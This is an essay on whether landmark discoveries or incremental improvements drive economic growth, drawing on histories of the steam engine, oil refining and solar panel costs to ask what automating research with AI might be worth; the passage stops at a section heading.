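# Landmark Discoveries or Incremental Improvement: What Drives Economic Growth, and What That Means for Automating Research

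## The question and why it is hard to answer

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces per person. Britain and Sweden have grown by about 1.5 per cent a year for two centuries, a rate that doubles income in under fifty years. Between 1300 and 1700 they hardly grew. Most economists hold that new technology sustains modern growth. The 2025 Nobel prize in economics went to three scholars who study how it does so. Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, received half. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who built a mathematical model of firms displacing one another with better products, shared the other half. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) called all three deserving winners but objected that nobody has yet fully explained innovation-driven growth.

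There is still dispute over which kind of innovation contributes most to economic growth. Some think it is landmark discoveries, the rare new ideas or devices that open a line of technology, such as the steam engine or the transformer (the design behind today's language models). Others think it is incremental improvements, the thousands of small gains that researchers, engineers and production workers make to things that already exist.

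Both views have serious defenders. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (1995), put the great inventions at the centre of Britain's Industrial Revolution. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar claim about biology. On the other side, some historians see small, cumulative improvements by mostly unknown craftsmen as the core of technological progress before the Industrial Revolution, as Mokyr reports in *Bottom-up or top-down?* (2017). The economist Robin Hanson extends this claim to innovation in general. Others argue that formal research explains rather little of economic growth.

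The disagreement has become practical because AI systems now do research. A system that is excellent at small improvements but poor at original ideas would seem to be worth a great deal if incremental improvement drives growth, and not much if landmark discoveries do. That inference is weaker than it looks, but explaining why requires some terms.

### Productivity, research and practice

Suppose a bakery produces 100 loaves a day. It can produce more by hiring a baker (more labour) or buying an oven (more capital). If the same bakers and ovens produce 110 loaves because someone found a better order for the work, the extra ten per cent is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

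Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a residual, a method set out in Merchants and Mechanics' *One Hundred and Fifty Years of American Growth* (2017). Suppose a country's output grows by 3 per cent, its capital by 3 per cent and its labour by 1 per cent, and capital has a weight of one third in production. The inputs then account for 3 × ⅓ + 1 × ⅔ ≈ 1.7 points of growth, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Clark (1993), in *Economic growth in history and in theory*, reports that income per hour worked in Germany rose by 4.4 per cent a year between 1950 and 1980. Greater efficiency contributed 3.1 points of this, and added capital contributed most of the rest. Clark thinks even this understates the role of efficiency, since Germans built more houses, roads and shops largely because they were getting richer.

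A residual measures technological progress only crudely, because it can also rise for other reasons. Peace, secure property and better markets let people specialise and trade, and Mokyr (2005), in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, attributes most growth before 1750 to gains of that kind. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2011), Mokyr also warns that income and productivity figures account poorly for entirely new products, so the effect of some of the greatest inventions hardly shows up in them. This bias understates the contribution of landmark discoveries, which matters when productivity figures seem to favour the incremental view.

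Research and development (R&D) is the research that an organisation pays for and records as such. If a bakery's owner pays two food chemists to develop bread that keeps longer, their wages count as R&D. Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of this effort. If it now takes four chemists to achieve the yearly gain in shelf life that two once did, research productivity has halved. The economist Matt Clancy observes in *What if we could automate invention?* that scientific and technological progress does seem to be getting harder. Learning by doing, by contrast, is improvement that comes from practice and needs no research budget, as when a baker burns fewer loaves in the second year than in the first.

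### Mokyr's macroinventions and microinventions

Economic historians usually describe the two kinds of innovation using terms Mokyr introduced in 1990. He defined microinventions as "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". A macroinvention is a radical new idea with no clear precedent. Microinventions correspond closely to incremental improvements, and macroinventions to landmark discoveries.

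Mokyr also proposed that macroinventions and microinventions have different causes, as Nuvolari (2026) explains in *Innovation as economic history*. In his account, macroinventions depend a lot on luck and respond only weakly to prices and profits, while microinventions are systematic and cumulative and follow economic incentives. Microinventions also account for much of the steady rise in productivity. If this is right, spending more on research produces improvements more reliably than breakthroughs.

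Nuvolari, Tartari and Tranchero (2021), in *Patterns of innovation during the Industrial Revolution*, tested the idea on all 13,070 patents granted in England between 1700 and 1850. They scored each patent by how often the engineering and legal literature of the time mentioned it, how often modern histories of technology list it, and how prominent its inventor is in biographical dictionaries. The top-scoring patents did not cluster in time, which is consistent with a large role for luck. The rest tended to follow breakthroughs and to move somewhat with the business cycle. These results support the distinction, though the index measures fame, which an invention may gain for reasons other than its usefulness. The paper also cites contrary evidence from earlier work by Khan and Sokoloff, who found that the "great inventors" of the nineteenth-century United States did respond to economic conditions.

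Mokyr doubts that either discoveries or incremental improvement can sustain growth alone, and he calls the choice between top-down and bottom-up innovation a red herring. Before 1700, Europe acquired the heavy plough, the windmill and the printing press, yet income per person barely moved, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Mokyr's explanation is that these new ideas did not lead to a flow of improvements and applications. He also argues that without new ideas about how nature works, the ingenuity of artisans would have met diminishing returns and progress would eventually have stopped.

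At least one case, which Mokyr himself cites, is hard to reconcile with the claim about diminishing returns. Productivity in British watchmaking rose continuously in the eighteenth century without any game-changing invention. How long small improvements can continue before they need a new idea seems to vary by industry, and Clark complains, with some justification, that Mokyr did not quantify this in his original theory.

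### Hanson's argument about lumps

Hanson came to the question through the debate on AI risk. Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and used to blog with Hanson, thought a single AI project might leap far ahead of all the others. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this would require AI progress to be unusually "lumpy", coming in a few large advances, whereas research on innovation indicates that most of innovation's value comes from many small ones. He allows exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

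His examples are mostly of smooth curves. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, he recalls a series showing the best locomotive of each period since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total gain. He adds a reason to expect this: a big insight usually needs many matching small ones before it works, and these spread its effect over time. (Note that this second point concedes something. A smooth curve is compatible with a big insight at the start of it.)

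Yudkowsky offered as a counterexample AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go without human knowledge of the game and surpassed earlier programs that had used it. Hanson replied that one big lump of progress, like one large earthquake, should not much change estimates of how such events are distributed, although two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed testing whether machine learning is lumpier than other fields by checking whether a few of its papers receive an unusually large share of citations. But most disciplines fall on the same curve once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year.

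The test has two limitations. First, as Hanson noted, citations might depend on a paper's *rank* within its field rather than the size of its advance, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress was. He thought this unlikely. Second, even if he is right, the result would show only that AI is an ordinary field, not how much of an ordinary field's progress comes from its best ideas.

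Two further points limit what follows from Hanson's position. First, progress made in many small steps can still be fast. In the 2019 interview he put human-level AI at least a century away. That forecast now looks far too long, but a rapid series of modest gains could have beaten it as easily as a few leaps. Second, he makes a large exception for changes in *how* people innovate. His 2022 Overcoming Bias post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* counts only four of these in the history of life: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. The economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under human culture, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. Automating research would be a candidate for a fifth, although Hanson suspects that the earlier jumps came from spreading innovations faster, not from creating them faster.

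### Who gets the credit?

Part of the dispute is about facts. Another part is about bookkeeping, and better data will not remove it.

Suppose a discovery leads to a machine 4 times better than the method it replaces. Over the following decades, engineers make fifty tweaks that each improve the machine by about 4.2 per cent. Together the tweaks make it another 8 times better, so it ends up 32 times better than the old method. How much of that improvement is due to the discovery?

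A natural way to divide the credit is to use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts the same. The discovery supplied two doublings and the tweaks three, so the discovery gets 40 per cent of the credit. If we count units of output instead, the discovery took output from 1 to 4, a gain of 3, and the tweaks took it from 4 to 32, a gain of 28, so the discovery gets only about a tenth. And if we ask how much of the gain would be missing without the discovery, the answer is all of it, because there would have been no machine to tweak.

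| Way of counting | The discovery | The fifty tweaks together |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain, logarithmic scale | 40% | 60% |
| Share of the gain, units of output | 10% | 90% |
| Final output lost without it | 97% (32 falls to 1) | 88% (32 falls to 4) |

The losses in the bottom row add up to far more than 100 per cent because, when two things work only together, removing either one can eliminate nearly all of the benefit.

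Credit is even harder to assign if the machine has to reach some threshold before anyone will buy it. If it must be ten times better than the old method to repay the cost of a factory, the discovery alone is commercially worthless, and so are the first twenty-two tweaks. The twenty-third takes the machine past that threshold, but it would be odd to credit that tweak with the whole industry. A reader of Overcoming Bias made the same point about the atomic bomb, where many improvements each added nothing to the explosive yield until together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

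Comparing the profits that innovations earn doesn't answer the question either. In Aghion and Howitt's model, as the Nobel Prize essay describes it, a firm with a slightly better product can take all of its rival's profit, which may be much more than society gains from the improvement. The displaced innovation then earns nothing more, even though its successor builds on it.

### Three questions, and the one that matters for automation

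Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions:

1. What share of the measured gains came from this kind of innovation?
2. How much would the world have lost if a given item had never existed?
3. What would one more unit of effort on this kind of innovation add now?

Hanson's locomotive example concerns the measured share, while the objection that there would be no locomotives without the steam engine concerns the loss. The loss also depends on substitutes. If a rival would have made the same discovery four years later, the world without the first inventor loses only four years of use. Neither quantity is enough to decide what a laboratory should do next or to estimate what automating its work would be worth. Both require knowing the value of additional effort, because that is what automation supplies.

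In the machine example, the best use of an engineer's time can change while the historical shares stay at 40 and 60 per cent. Suppose an engineer can spend a month either on a further tweak worth 4.2 per cent or on a search for a second fourfold discovery. In logarithmic terms, the search is the better bet only if its chance of success exceeds about 3 per cent, so an engineer with a 1 per cent chance should tweak. If the easy tweaks run out and the next one adds only 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.7 per cent, and the same engineer should search instead.

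This still leaves out part of a discovery's value. A published commentary on *Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution* quotes the economic historian Robert Allen, who counts among an invention's benefits "the door it opens to further improvements". But those improvements also take effort, so one cannot simply credit the discovery with their full value.

The value of more effort also depends on the kind of effort. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay (Cunningham 2025), considers AI that proposes new ideas that people must still test, using drug trials or computer time. If good ideas are scattered at random, better proposals do not help at all and the speed of testing limits progress, but if there is a hidden structure that AI can learn, it could help a great deal. This is true whether the ideas are large or small.

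Incremental improvement can also be difficult, and it can be research. In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) studied the craftsmen who adapted and debugged the great inventions, and they attribute Britain's lead partly to its supply of these craftsmen. They were exceptionally skilled, and most had trained as apprentices. Many published their work and joined in technical debates. Over 40 per cent of the sample never took out a patent, so patent records miss a good part of what they did.

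Some improvements also needed laboratory science. Bleaching held up the textile industry in the late eighteenth century, and Mokyr (2010), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the Study of Innovation*, doubts that anyone could have solved the problem without Scheele's discovery of chlorine and Berthollet's discovery that it bleaches. These were discoveries in chemistry, but for cloth manufacturers they improved one step of an existing process. So even if small improvements produce most growth, automating research might still achieve a lot, depending on how many of those improvements come out of laboratories and how many come only from running the factory.

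## Steam power in Britain, 1712 to 1910

The steam engine is a good first test because engineers recorded how much coal it burned per unit of work for nearly two centuries, and economic historians have estimated how much it added to British growth.

### How the engine changed

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It depended on a scientific discovery of the previous century, that air has weight. The engine filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed cold water into it. The steam condensed and left a partial vacuum, so the air outside pushed the piston down, and a rocking beam pulled the pump rod up. But every stroke chilled the cylinder, and the next steam had to heat it up again. This wasted so much fuel that only coal mines could use the early engines, by burning coal too broken up to sell, as *The Steam Engine* (2018) explains.

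For sixty years the basic design stayed the same while its performance improved. Makers replaced brass cylinders with cheaper cast-iron ones, and operators made many small adjustments. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton built an experimental engine at his house and varied one part at a time until he found the best proportions. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) reports that Smeaton's 1772 engine did almost twice as much work per bushel of coal as earlier ones.

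James Watt also began with small changes. He tried a wooden cylinder, and he measured out just enough cold water to condense the steam. He learned from these experiments that the cylinder had to stay hot to save fuel but had to get cold to make a good vacuum, and that no adjustment could achieve both in one vessel. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, the separate condenser, which stayed cold while the cylinder stayed hot. Here, at least, solving the problem required a new idea. The idea still needed a lot of engineering. The first full-scale engines came in 1776, and they owed much to John Wilkinson's new machine for boring cylinders accurately.

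The next gains came from higher pressure. Watt used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure, partly because he feared explosions, and his patent was so broad that he could block most rivals until it expired in 1800. Richard Trevithick and others then built engines that let in a small amount of high-pressure steam and closed the valve early, so that the expanding steam pushed the piston the rest of the way. This got more work from the same steam. High pressure required a stronger boiler, and Trevithick designed one with the fire in a tube running through the water. In 1812 he combined high pressure with Watt's condenser in the first "Cornish" engine, which pumped water from the tin and copper mines of Cornwall.

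A compound engine expands the steam twice, first in a small cylinder and then in a large one. Jonathan Hornblower patented this design in 1781, but compounding saves much fuel only above about 60 pounds per square inch, far more than his boiler supplied. Arthur Woolf tried again at higher pressure. In 1825 a Cornish mine installed a compound engine and a single-cylinder engine to compare them. They performed equally well, and engineers chose the single cylinder because it cost less. Compounding did not spread widely until the 1840s and 1850s, some sixty years after Hornblower's patent, because it needed better boilers.

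### Watt's share of the gain

According to Allen (2010), *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, pumping engines burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work one horsepower does in an hour) in 1727 and 3 pounds in 1847. The very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century burned 2 pounds, according to Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. The table shows the steps in between, using *The Steam Engine* for the Newcomen engines and converted figures from Nuvolari for Watt's. The last column divides the total gain among the steps on a logarithmic scale.

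| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engine, 1727 | 44 lb | – |
| Newcomen engine after small improvements, 1760s | 30 lb | 12% |
| Smeaton's improved Newcomen engine, 1772 | 17.6 lb | 17% |
| Watt's first engines | 9.4 lb | 20% |
| Watt's mature design | 6.5 lb | 12% |
| Cornish engines, 1847 | 3 lb | 25% |
| Very high-pressure engines, early 1900s | 2 lb | 13% |

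On these figures, Watt's condenser accounted for about a fifth of the gain over the whole period, or 23 per cent if the series stops in 1847. Including the later refinements by Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton raises the whole-period share to 32 per cent.

These shares are rough because the series mixes typical engines with the best of their day. Crafts puts Watt's engine at 12.5 pounds, which would reduce the condenser's share to 11 per cent. Comparing Watt's mature design with the ordinary Newcomen engine raises the share to 49 per cent, but this also credits Watt with Smeaton's gain.

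The choice of comparison affected what mines paid at the time. Boulton and Watt charged them a third of the money they saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. The agreed standard left out Smeaton's improvements, which were worth another 40 or 50 per cent in performance. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (Pole, 1844) records that this later became a grievance. For a Watt engine of average performance in 1793, including Smeaton's work in the standard would have roughly halved the calculated saving, and therefore the royalty.

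Newcomen gets no credit in this table because the series starts with his engine. This is another case of the attribution problem, which no choice of scale solves. The table can show only that most of the improvement in fuel use after Newcomen's engine came from people other than Watt.

High pressure may have been a second landmark discovery, but much of the gain in efficiency in Cornwall came well after Trevithick's first engine. In 1793, the average Watt engine there lifted 19.6 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal, a measure known as "duty". The Cornish average was 28 million by 1821, nine years after Trevithick's engine, and above 50 million by 1844. On a logarithmic scale, more than 60 per cent of that gain came after 1821.

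### How Cornish engineers shared their results

Cornish mines had to bring in their coal by sea from Wales, so their owners had a strong reason to save it. Yet when Watt's patent expired and the royalties stopped, the owners let their engines deteriorate for a decade. In 1811 a group of mine managers began publishing a monthly report, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design, operating methods and duty of each engine. The managers wanted to spread the best methods and make the engineers compete.

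*Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) treats this as a clear case of what Allen calls collective invention, in which rivals publish their designs and results and build on each other's work. In 1844, Pole described the changes since 1821 as minute. Engineers used steam at higher pressure and cut it off earlier, enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and took great care to prevent heat from escaping. Pole found it hard to say who had made which change, or when. Together, the changes raised the best engines' duty from 47 million to over 100 million, equivalent to less than 2 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour.

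Sharing benefited both investors and engineers. Investors usually held stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, so a good entry in the *Reporter* advertised their work. Resentment of Watt's patent also encouraged sharing. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari calculates that Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 per cent before 1813 to 0.9 per cent over the next forty years, when its engines were the best in the country. Woolf tried to charge royalties on his compound engine, but most mines waited for the patent to run out.

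It is less certain how much of the progress was due to the *Reporter*. It started within a year of Trevithick's engine, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The textile districts of northern England had no such publication and kept Watt's low-pressure engines until the late 1840s. This suggests that sharing helped, but coal was also cheap in those districts, so more efficient engines would have saved them less money. I put more weight on Pole's description of how the work was done than on the timing.

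The engineers also worked without a correct theory. In 1838 G. H. Palmer, reasoning from the accepted view that heat was a fluid, calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, a figure Cornwall's best engine had already passed by 1821. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saves fuel until around 1850, and the steam engine was one of the puzzles that led them to the explanation. Theory then encouraged engineers to pursue still higher pressures. But the Cornish gains slowed after about 1846, which fits Mokyr's expectation that small improvements eventually meet diminishing returns.

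### When steam began to raise productivity

Better engines raise national productivity only if people install them. In 1800, British steam engines supplied 35,000 horsepower and water wheels 120,000. Steam power matched water power only in 1830, then grew to about 2 million horsepower by 1870 and 9.7 million by 1907.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to the growth of output per worker by adding two parts. The first is the growth in steam capital per worker, weighted by that capital's share of national income. The second is TFP growth within steam power itself, which he inferred from its falling cost. For example, a year's use of one horsepower cost £7.90 in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in constant prices. Multiplying the saving of £3.90 by 9.7 million horsepower gives about £38 million, or 1.8 per cent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. He made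 similar estimates for railways.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Crafts's national figures imply that output per worker grew by about 1.15 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, so steam supplied roughly a quarter of that growth. Before 1830, growth was much slower and steam supplied about a twentieth of it. In this working paper, Crafts put the delay between Watt's engine and its main effect at about eighty years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), places the peak effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

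The same figures show why late improvements tend to count for more than early ones in growth accounts. TFP in steam power rose by 2.8 per cent a year in 1760–1800, nearly as fast as the 3.5 per cent of 1850–1870. Yet its contribution to national growth was about twelve times larger in the later period, because Britain had many more engines. A 10 per cent saving on a machine that hardly anyone owns is worth little in the year it is made, even if every later machine includes the improvement.

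### What Britain would have lost without steam

Crafts's cost calculation is an example of a "social saving", which compares the cost of providing a service with a new technology to the cost of providing it with the next best one. Leunig defines it as the fall in price multiplied by the quantity bought after the innovation. If a million people pay $8 for something that used to cost $10, the social saving is $2 million.

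In *Steam Power and British Industrialization to 1860* (1978), Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that Watt's engines saved at most about 0.2 per cent of national income in 1800, or around six weeks of growth at the rate of the time. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel calculated that moving goods by canal and road instead of rail would have cost the United States about 5 per cent of GDP in 1890, and he concluded that no single innovation had been vital to the century's growth.

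The method overstates the benefit of steam in one respect, because it assumes that people would have bought just as much at the old price, when many would have gone without. The more common complaint is that comparing fuel bills leaves out steam's effect on other inventions. Steam was a general purpose technology, meaning one that starts out crude, spreads to many uses and makes other inventions possible or more valuable.

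This reply can be roughly tested. If steam made other industries more efficient without their paying for it, the benefit should appear in economy-wide TFP. Between 1780 and 1831 British TFP grew by only 0.3 per cent a year, so even if steam had caused all of that growth, the benefit would have been small. The history suggests it was close to zero. Von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and that canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into large industrial centres.

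After 1850 the reply is much stronger. TFP grew by 0.75 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, and steam engines and railways directly account for about 0.2 points of that at their peak. If steam was indirectly responsible for all the rest, its total contribution in 1850–1870 was about 0.9 points a year instead of 0.38. The truth presumably lies somewhere between. (Even 0.9 could be too low if steam also encouraged investment in other things, which growth accounting records as capital.)

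However, much of this hidden benefit would come from later improvements, not from Newcomen's or Watt's engines. In *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine, whose better valves gave factories smoother power for less fuel. They argue that it helped American manufacturers move to cities from the riverside sites that water power had required. The Corliss engine reached Britain in 1861, almost 150 years after Newcomen's engine.

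According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), a typical ocean steamship in the 1860s burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour and could not compete with sail on the route to China because the coal took up too much of the hold. Alfred Holt entered the China tea trade in 1866 with the *Agamemnon*, which had a compound engine. Allen argues that fuel efficiency also widened the use of steam engines on land. At 3 pounds per horsepower-hour, the local price of coal hardly mattered, and engines that had once been profitable only beside British coal mines could be used anywhere in the world.

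## Rayon, oil refining and solar panels: where falling costs came from

Coal per horsepower-hour measures one cost of one machine. For a few later industries, economists and engineers have explained why the total cost of a product fell, and some have separated the effect of a new process from the effect of later improvements to it.

The American chemical company DuPont gave the economist Samuel Hollander access to thirty years of detailed cost records from its rayon plants and let him question its staff. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) attributed a very high proportion of the plants' efficiency gains to technical change. That proportion includes both large and small changes, so it does not by itself show which contributed more.

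### New processes in oil refining

Refiners "crack" heavy oil by splitting its large molecules into smaller ones that make good petrol. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced nine commercially successful cracking processes. The first, in 1913, used heat and pressure, and refiners had to shut it down every day or so for cleaning. Four continuous processes followed in the early 1920s. In 1936 the French inventor Eugène Houdry's process added a catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. Between 1942 and 1950 oil companies made catalytic cracking continuous too.

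Enos divided the life of each process into two phases. The alpha phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant. The beta phase runs from then until the next process takes over, and covers improvements from building larger units, adopting advances from other industries and gaining skill in operation. Enos then compared the inputs each process needed at the end of each phase per 100,000 ton-miles of transport, a unit that reflects the quality of the petrol as well as the quantity. Enos wrote that for the heat-and-pressure processes, the later improvements mattered as much as the original innovations by almost any measure except originality.

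The comparison is somewhat unfair to new processes, because each one is measured against an old process that engineers have spent years improving. Suppose improvements bring the cost of an old process down from 100 to 60 but can't lower it further. A new process starts at 55, and improvements bring it down to 30. The comparison credits the alpha phase of the new process with a gain of 5 and the beta phase with 25, although refiners could not have got below 60 without the new process.

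Fluid catalytic cracking, in which the catalyst is a powder that flows like a liquid, is one of the most important ideas in oil refining. But when it was introduced in 1942, it was no more profitable than existing processes, according to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, a study from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Its value came from fifty years of improvements, none as important as the original idea.

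On the other hand, refining would have lost little without most of the individual inventors. Three of the four continuous processes of the 1920s go back to ideas that different people had in about 1909. When Houdry's process proved its worth, a group of rival companies set out to invent around the patents and developed their own fluid process in six years. Houdry's own contribution looks harder to replace, because he directed the work throughout the nine years between the first successful petrol and a commercial plant.

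### A cost equation for solar panels

The breakdown for solar panels is more detailed. Their cost has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total capacity ever made. This pattern alone does not identify the cause, because factories also grow, companies spend more on research and workers gain practice as production doubles.

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) modelled the cost of a typical silicon panel with an engineering equation. They filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012, then calculated how much each variable had contributed to the change in cost. In 2015 dollars, a panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

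In words, and leaving out constants, the equation is:

**cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (wafer area × efficiency × yield)**

A solar cell is made from a wafer, a thin slice of silicon. Efficiency is the share of sunlight that the panel turns into electricity, and yield is the share of output that is not faulty. The cost of silicon depends on the wafer's area, the silicon used per unit of area (including what is lost in sawing) and the price of silicon. The cost of other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, also scales with area. Plant costs, which consist of labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, fall by about 17 per cent per panel each time the plant doubles in size.

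Material use and power output both rise in proportion to a wafer's area, so a larger wafer doesn't reduce the material cost per watt. It lowers the total cost per watt only by spreading the plant costs over more watts.

The contribution of any one variable is harder to measure, because the variables multiply each other. Panel efficiency, for example, rose from 8 to 13 per cent between 1980 and 2001. That rise would have saved $11.18 per watt if it had come before the other changes, when panels were still expensive, but only $2.55 if it had come after them.

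Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by using a typical value of each cost over the period. Silicon cost $10.88 per watt in 1980 and $0.56 in 2001. Its typical value is the fall divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio:

(10.88 − 0.56) ÷ ln(10.88 ÷ 0.56) ≈ $3.48

The same calculation gives $3.91 for other materials and $4.94 for plant costs. Efficiency affects all three, so its contribution is their sum multiplied by the logarithm of the improvement:

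(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(13 ÷ 8) ≈ $5.98

The published figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is $5.96, or 24 per cent of the total fall of $24.99. Calculated this way, all the variables' contributions add up exactly to the total.

| Variable | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Main cause assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% | R&D |
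| Other materials, cost per area | – | – | – | 22% | 14% | Half R&D, half scale |
| Silicon price, per kg | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% | Other, then scale |
| Silicon used, as a thickness | 2.5 mm | 0.86 mm | 0.4 mm | 15% | 8% | R&D |
| Wafer area | 90 cm² | 156 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | R&D |
| Plant size, per year | 1 MW | 13 MW | 1,000 MW | 8% | 36% | Scale |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% | Learning by doing |
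| Remaining plant costs | – | – | – | −5% | 4% | Other |

No single variable dominates, which Kavlak and colleagues suggest may be why the cost fell so steadily. The two periods fit this explanation. Efficiency improved by 2.3 per cent a year before 2001 and by only 1.4 per cent a year afterwards. Yet the total cost fell faster in the second period, by about 11 per cent a year instead of 9, largely because plants grew 75-fold. So one kind of improvement can meet diminishing returns, as Mokyr expects, while the technology as a whole does not. Some of these sources of improvement will run out, because yield cannot exceed 100 per cent and plants cannot keep growing 75-fold every decade.

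### Research, scale and practice

The last column of the table involves more judgement than the rest. Kavlak and colleagues counted a change as R&D if it needed a laboratory or some non-routine production work, such as an experimental production line. They counted it as learning by doing only if it was small and came from repeating routine manufacturing. They classed savings from larger plants and buying in bulk as economies of scale. They put the fall in the price of silicon before 2001 under "other", because it came mostly from the computer chip industry, whose rejected wafers solar companies bought.

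By this calculation, R&D accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost over the whole period, scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent. But these are shares of dollars saved, and nearly nine tenths of the savings came before 2001, when panels were expensive. The last column below instead weights each period by the logarithm of the factor by which costs fell (7.1 in the first period and 3.8 in the second).

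| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period, in dollars | Whole period, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D | 61% | 43% | 59% | 53% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% | 30% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% | 9% |

R&D comes first either way, but this doesn't show that landmark discoveries mattered more, because almost all the R&D here improved a kind of panel that already existed. Most incremental improvement in solar panels was research of this kind. Engineers textured the surface of the wafers and added coatings so that they reflected less light, and learned to saw thinner slices.

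The figure for learning by doing is the least certain. Kavlak and colleagues accept that practice may also have helped to reduce silicon use and enlarge wafers, both of which they assigned to R&D. In the extreme case where practice accounted for all of both changes, its share would rise from 7 per cent to about a third, and R&D's share would fall to about a third.

The research also depended partly on the market. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar power, caused about 60 per cent of the fall in cost. This assumes that companies did half of the effective research, a rough guess based on spending, and that they did it because sales were growing. Even if company research had achieved nothing, the growing market would still account for roughly a third of the fall, through economies of scale and practice in manufacturing.

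The equation can also be used to estimate what panels would have cost with the research but without the other changes, which is closer to the question of automation. If the variables assigned to R&D had improved as they did, along with half of the improvement in other materials, while plant size, yield and the price of silicon stayed at their 1980 levels, a panel would have cost about $4.50 per watt in 2012, more than it actually cost in 2001. With everything else and no R&D, it would have cost about $6.40. Both are far above the actual $1.08 because the gains multiply.

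This calculation separates the effects of research and scale, but the two were partly linked, because few people would have built a 1,000-megawatt plant to make 1980 panels. It still suggests that an AI system able to do all of this research, but not to build factories or find customers, would have cut costs much less than the industry did. Faster research might have made up some of the difference.

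### Why an earlier study gave scale far more credit

Gregory Nemet had published a similar decomposition in 2006. For 1980–2001, Kavlak and colleagues compare the results as follows:

| Variable | Nemet | Kavlak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plant size | 46% | 8% |
| Silicon price | 12% | 18% |
| Silicon used | 3% | 15% |
| Wafer area | 3% | 11% |
| Yield | 2% | 7% |

The two studies give very different estimates of how much plant size contributed, and much of the difference comes from modelling choices. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as plants grow, while Kavlak and colleagues assumed that only non-material costs do, but more steeply. Nemet also left out the cost of materials other than silicon, which accounts for 22 per cent of the fall in the later study.

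The two studies also differ in their unit of plant size. Nemet used watts per year, and the later study by Kavlak and colleagues used panels per year, which is clearly better. If a plant makes the same number of panels but they become more efficient, its output in watts rises even though it hasn't grown in a way that should make it cheaper to run. Measuring plant size in watts therefore risks counting the efficiency gain twice.

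These choices explain only part of the gap. Applying Nemet's weaker scale effect to all costs and measuring plants in watts raises the share of plant size in the newer figures from 8 to about 23 per cent, still only half of 46 per cent. The rest must come from other differences in data and method. Kavlak and colleagues based their own scale effect on a comparison of two plant sizes in a single source from 1997, so I would not treat their 8 per cent as precise either. It seems safe to say that scale mattered much more after 2001 than before, but exactly how much it mattered before is uncertain.

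### Eighty-one innovations, many of them borrowed

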